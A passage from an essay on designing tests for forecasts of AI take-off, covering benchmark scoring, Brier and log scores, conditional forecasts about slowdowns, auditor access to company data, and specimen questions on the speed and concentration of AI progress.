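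One such error appeared in a LEAP survey that closed in December 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so one lucky solution can move a model past a threshold.

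A combined index such as the ECI is more robust, but perfect scores are still a problem. In the ECI formula, a score of 100% on a benchmark corresponds to infinite capability, so analysts have to substitute a slightly lower score. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, a score of 99% implies a capability of 168, while 99.9% implies about 180. Results from harder tests reduce the effect of this substitution, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the choice of substitute score affects Epoch AI's new version of the index.

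*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains the new version's direct comparisons between models, which are still useful for a test like this. A question can resolve on whether one model is better with at least 95% probability, instead of whether its score is a fraction of a point higher. The rules should also state in advance when a benchmark becomes too easy to count, for example once the leading models pass 90%, and what replaces it.

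### Evidence from inside the companies

The judge will need data that developers don't publish, such as scores for unreleased models and the split of chips between experiments and customers. METR had access to unpublished evidence when it assessed Anthropic, but some of that evidence was redacted. METR was allowed to say whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether METR chose the best one.

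A test with fixed questions could get around part of this problem. Anthropic redacted details but let METR share its broadest conclusions freely. An auditor who published only yes-or-no answers would reveal much less than one who published a graph of algorithmic progress. Two auditors could also answer the questions independently, using the same private data, and the public would learn whether they agreed.

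Companies may withdraw voluntary access if the findings embarrass them. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring companies to send standardised reports to officials and outside auditors. They find that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify what to measure. They ask for data on how much companies spend on human researchers, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers, to help estimate the returns to research effort. Governments could also place auditors permanently inside AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants.

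Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a longer list of 14 measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They consider headcount, the use of computing power and capital's share of research spending relatively easy for companies to track, and think outsiders could estimate the first two from public sources. Capital's share should rise if AI is replacing researchers. They suggest that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps combine them into industry-wide totals. Such totals would help test forecasts of speed but not of concentration, because the total would be the same whether five companies each had a fifth of the chips or one company had nearly all of them.

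### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so forecasters need a score that rewards good probabilities. The most common is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 to an event that happens. They score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If the event doesn't happen, they score 0.49 and 0.04.

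The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If the event happens, the same two forecasters, who gave it probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, score 0.36 and 1.61. The difference is 1.25, and e^1.25 is 3.5, the ratio of 0.7 to 0.2, so someone who had trusted both forecasters equally should now trust the first 3.5 times as much as the second.

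Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 1.00. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2, and a forecast of 0% would have scored infinitely badly. In some disputes about take-off, one side considers the outcome almost impossible, so it makes sense to report both scores.

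Both scores encourage honesty, which simpler rules may not. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely but considers announcing 100% to look decisive. The honest forecast would average a Brier score of 0.21 and the exaggerated one 0.30, where lower is better. If the organisers instead used the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the honest forecast would average 0.42 and the exaggerated one 0.30, so the forecaster could improve their expected score by exaggerating.

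A forecaster can predict the length of take-off by giving probabilities for several time limits. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance of getting from an AC to superintelligence within a year and a 60% chance within three years. The AI Futures Model gave 26% and 43%. If take-off takes two years, Lifland's average Brier score over the two limits will be 0.13 and the model's 0.20. If it takes ten years, the scores will be 0.23 and 0.13.

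### When somebody slows AI down

Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a SAR in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a pause would leave it untested. The usual practice is to cancel a conditional forecast when its condition fails. That is fair to the forecaster, but people may argue that any small delay counts as a slowdown, and the cancelled forecasts may not be typical.

Suppose governments would pause 60% of fast take-offs but only 20% of slow ones, because fast ones are more alarming. A fast take-off would then be three times as likely as a slow one to go unscored. The bias could also be reversed, since a very fast take-off might leave governments no time to act.

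A better approach is to ask each forecaster for three probabilities. The values here are only an example:

- a 25% chance of a substantial slowdown before the end of 2027
- a 60% chance of a SAR by then if there is no slowdown
- a 20% chance of a SAR by then if there is one

Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance of a slowdown, a 20% chance of SAR if there is one, and a 60% chance of SAR if there isn't. Together these forecasts imply an overall chance of SAR of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 50%, which the judge can score whatever happens. If a slowdown comes and no SAR appears, the forecaster gets Brier scores of 0.56 for the slowdown, 0.04 for the 20% forecast and 0.25 for the overall forecast. The 60% forecast goes unscored because its condition wasn't met. By these scores, the forecaster misjudged politics more than technology.

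Forecasters may well be good at predicting take-off speed but bad at predicting market concentration. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who predicted AI's technical progress well have a much worse record on politics, geopolitics and culture. Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted chatbots, agents and enough revenue to pay for training runs costing over $100 million, but most of its political forecasts did not come true.

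Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* reports the combined estimate of a panel of Swift Centre forecasters. They gave a 19% chance that voluntary or compulsory measures would delay TED-AI by a year or more. Adding the panel's estimated delays to the AI Futures Project's forecasts makes the median dates for TED-AI seven to nine months later. This calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely however fast AI is advancing. The panel's answers cast doubt on that assumption. Four members, who tended to expect AI to advance soonest, gave a 25–30% chance of at least a month's delay from government action, while the other four gave 55–70%.

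The definition of a slowdown also needs a baseline, because some panel members thought existing safety measures might already have caused a month's delay. A question could define a slowdown as a law, an agreement or a public company decision that stops or caps AI research for at least three months beyond current practice. It should also specify who slowed down. If only the leading company pauses, its rivals catch up, and the shorter lag would not show whether leads normally last.

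A pause during take-off also makes its length ambiguous. Suppose an AC arrives in January 2028, a one-year pause begins that July, and TED-AI arrives in January 2030. Take-off lasted 24 months by the calendar, or 12 excluding the pause. But chips pile up during a pause, so progress afterwards could be faster than it would have been. The judge should publish both lengths, and forecasters should say in advance which one they are predicting.

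None of this shows what a slowdown would cause. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains that a conditional forecast can mislead when the condition has causes of its own. If governments step in only when AI is advancing unusually fast, TED-AI could arrive earlier on average in the futures with a slowdown, even though every slowdown delayed it. Forecasters can reduce the problem by holding other facts fixed, such as the pace of AI progress before the intervention. People can seldom keep track of so many combinations of conditions, but AI forecasters could. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* already has AI models forecast catastrophic risks every week, including how the risks change if capabilities advance faster or slower than expected. Alexander reports that AI models now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but about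 a year ago they did significantly worse on conditional ones.

### Eight specimen questions

The questions below come in two groups, and each group would have its own score. "Leading developer" means one of the five companies with the most capable models on the decision date.

| Question about speed | Decision date | Data source | "Yes" favours | "No" favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does TED-AI arrive within 36 months of the first AC? | 36 months after the panel's date for the AC | Expert panel with access to company data | Strong feedback from AI to AI research | Compute bottlenecks, or ideas that quickly get harder to find |
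| Does the top ECI score rise by at least 14 points in 2027, and by at least 1.5 times as many points in 2028? | 31 January 2029 | ECI, with all scores re-estimated together | Compounding progress | A steady or slowing pace |
| With chips and staff held constant, does a research group improve its software at least as fast in the second half of a year as in the first? | 30 June 2028 | Trial inside a company, with an outside auditor | Returns to research effort (r) of at least 1 | Returns below 1, or a compute bottleneck |
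| Does AI make overall progress at least 4 times as fast at any leading developer? | 31 December 2027 | Outside assessment with internal access | A take-off that starts soon | A later start, or weaker effects of AI on research |

The AI Futures Project earlier estimated that going from an AC to TED-AI would take 1.5 years at full speed. The group would therefore assign a probability near 50% to this happening within 18 months, and a sceptic's probability might not be very different. The two sides should disagree more about a 36-month limit. If no AC arrives by the end of 2035, the judge would cancel this question.

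The growth question compares gains over two years because a single year's gain can't show whether progress is accelerating or just moving at a faster but constant pace. Each year's gain should be measured from a line fitted through that year's record scores. Otherwise, a release delayed from December to January could decide the answer. Epoch AI would need to preserve its data and methods so that anyone could repeat the calculation.

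The trial with constant chips comes closest to testing a software intelligence explosion directly. Chan and colleagues cite a related definition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. No leading developer is likely to meet those conditions by accident while the supply of new chips is growing so fast. Outsiders might also miss a lull in compute growth. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that by early 2026 no company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, but they were extremely unsure because companies disclose so little. A company would therefore have to set aside a fixed set of chips for one group. That group could use only AI that it had improved itself, because progress made elsewhere would otherwise affect the result.

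Even a well-run trial would detect only strong effects. If r were 1.2, the time software takes to double would shrink so slowly that noise could easily hide the change in a year with only two or three doublings. If r were 2, the change would be easier to see. Running several groups in parallel, or extending the trial to two years, would narrow the range of plausible values for r. The result might also differ at the scale of the largest training runs.

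The threshold for AI's speed-up is four because current estimates are so imprecise. METR's range for Anthropic was so wide that, with a threshold of two, repeated assessments could give different answers.

| Question about concentration | Decision date | Data source | "Yes" favours | "No" favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the second-placed company more than 6 months behind the leader? | 31 December 2027 | Dated scores for internal models, from an auditor | One company breaking away | Several companies close together in time |
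| Is the leader more than 10 ECI points ahead of the second-placed company? | 31 December 2027 | The same scores | One company with much greater ability | Companies of similar ability |
| Does one company use more than half of the leading developers' combined computing power? | 31 December 2027 | Company reports, with chip sales and data-centre records as a check | A leader that rivals lack the means to follow | Rivals with the means to repeat the leader's work |
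| Does one company earn more than half of the leading developers' combined revenue from AI models in 2027? | 30 April 2028 | Audited accounts | A market tipping towards one firm | Continued competition for customers |

A fair test needs separate questions about the lag in months and the gap in ability, because the conversion between them depends on the pace of progress. At the recent pace, ten points of progress take more than eight months. A gap above ten points with a lag under six months would therefore suggest fast progress and close rivals, the combination that Sacks left out of his argument. A long lag with a small gap would suggest that progress had slowed.

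A fair test should count computing power toward the company that uses it rather than the one that owns it, since developers rent from one another. Bogaart and colleagues report that new chips can improve the running of models by much more than their raw speed suggests, so measuring companies' shares by raw speed could understate the position of a company with newer hardware.

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* leaves Google out of its revenue data. A company that includes AI in its search engine and office software can also divide its revenue between AI and other products in several ways, so the auditor would have to choose a rule before seeing the results.

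Take-off may not have started by the end of 2027, in which case the answers to the concentration questions would describe only the starting positions. The judge should ask the questions again when the panel announces the first SAR and once more a year later. A small lead that grows between those two dates would be much better evidence of a breakaway than a large lead beforehand.

### There may be only one take-off

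Forecasting researchers usually judge people on many questions, because scores on only a few depend mostly on luck. Suppose the right probability for every question in a set is 70%, and one forecaster says 70% each time while another says 60%. On average, it would take about 140 independent questions for the evidence to favour the better forecaster by 20 to 1. Take-off will happen at most once, and the eight specimen questions are far from independent, since a single breakthrough could change most of the answers.

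One event can still separate forecasts that are far apart. If one forecaster gives an 80% chance of TED-AI within 36 months of an AC and another gives 20%, the result will favour one of them by 4 to 1. It would hardly distinguish a forecast of 60% from one of 50%. People could therefore learn a good deal from a single take-off about whether to believe Kokotajlo or Erdil in general, but almost nothing about whose detailed model was better.

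Researchers would have more observations if several companies passed through the same milestones. Three companies that each went from an AC to a SAR would give three transition times to compare, though these would be more alike if the companies copied each other. Researchers can also test forecasters' methods in simulated worlds that can be replayed. Alexander describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that uses *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it many times to see the range of outcomes and the effect of the change. These tests can show whether a forecaster handles conditional questions well, but not whether AI research has increasing returns.

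A worse problem is that, if take-off lasts a year, the 36-month question will be settled too late to inform the most important decisions. *Conditional Trees* (2024), from the website Metaculus, pairs a question about human survival to 2100 with four earlier indicators. Forecasters say now what they would believe about 2100 given each possible outcome of each indicator. Governments and companies could do the same for take-off, as Christiano did before losing the olympiad bet. They could also decide now what they would do if AI's speed-up passed a factor of four, to avoid having to negotiate a response during an explosion.

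The speed-up assessment and the constant-chips trial could produce results before an AC becomes TED-AI, so they offer the best partial answer to this objection. Company data on automation could give an even earlier signal. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This share measures how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up progress, so it is better evidence about when take-off starts than about how long it lasts.

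Forecasts can also change what they predict. Lifland and colleagues used their November forecast to argue that an industry-wide pause was urgent. If companies pause in response, a SAR in 2027 becomes less likely, and a successful warning could look like a failed prediction. A forecast of an imminent breakaway could instead persuade rivals to hurry. Developers might also train their models for the benchmarks in the test, which is a reason for the judge to keep some tasks secret.

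Forecasting a slowdown separately deals with part of the problem of people reacting to forecasts, since a pause then doesn't count against the technical forecast. Short deadlines also help because they give people less time to react. The returns to research effort, r, should be least affected, because publishing an estimate of r may change how many people do AI research but doesn't change how hard the next idea is to find.
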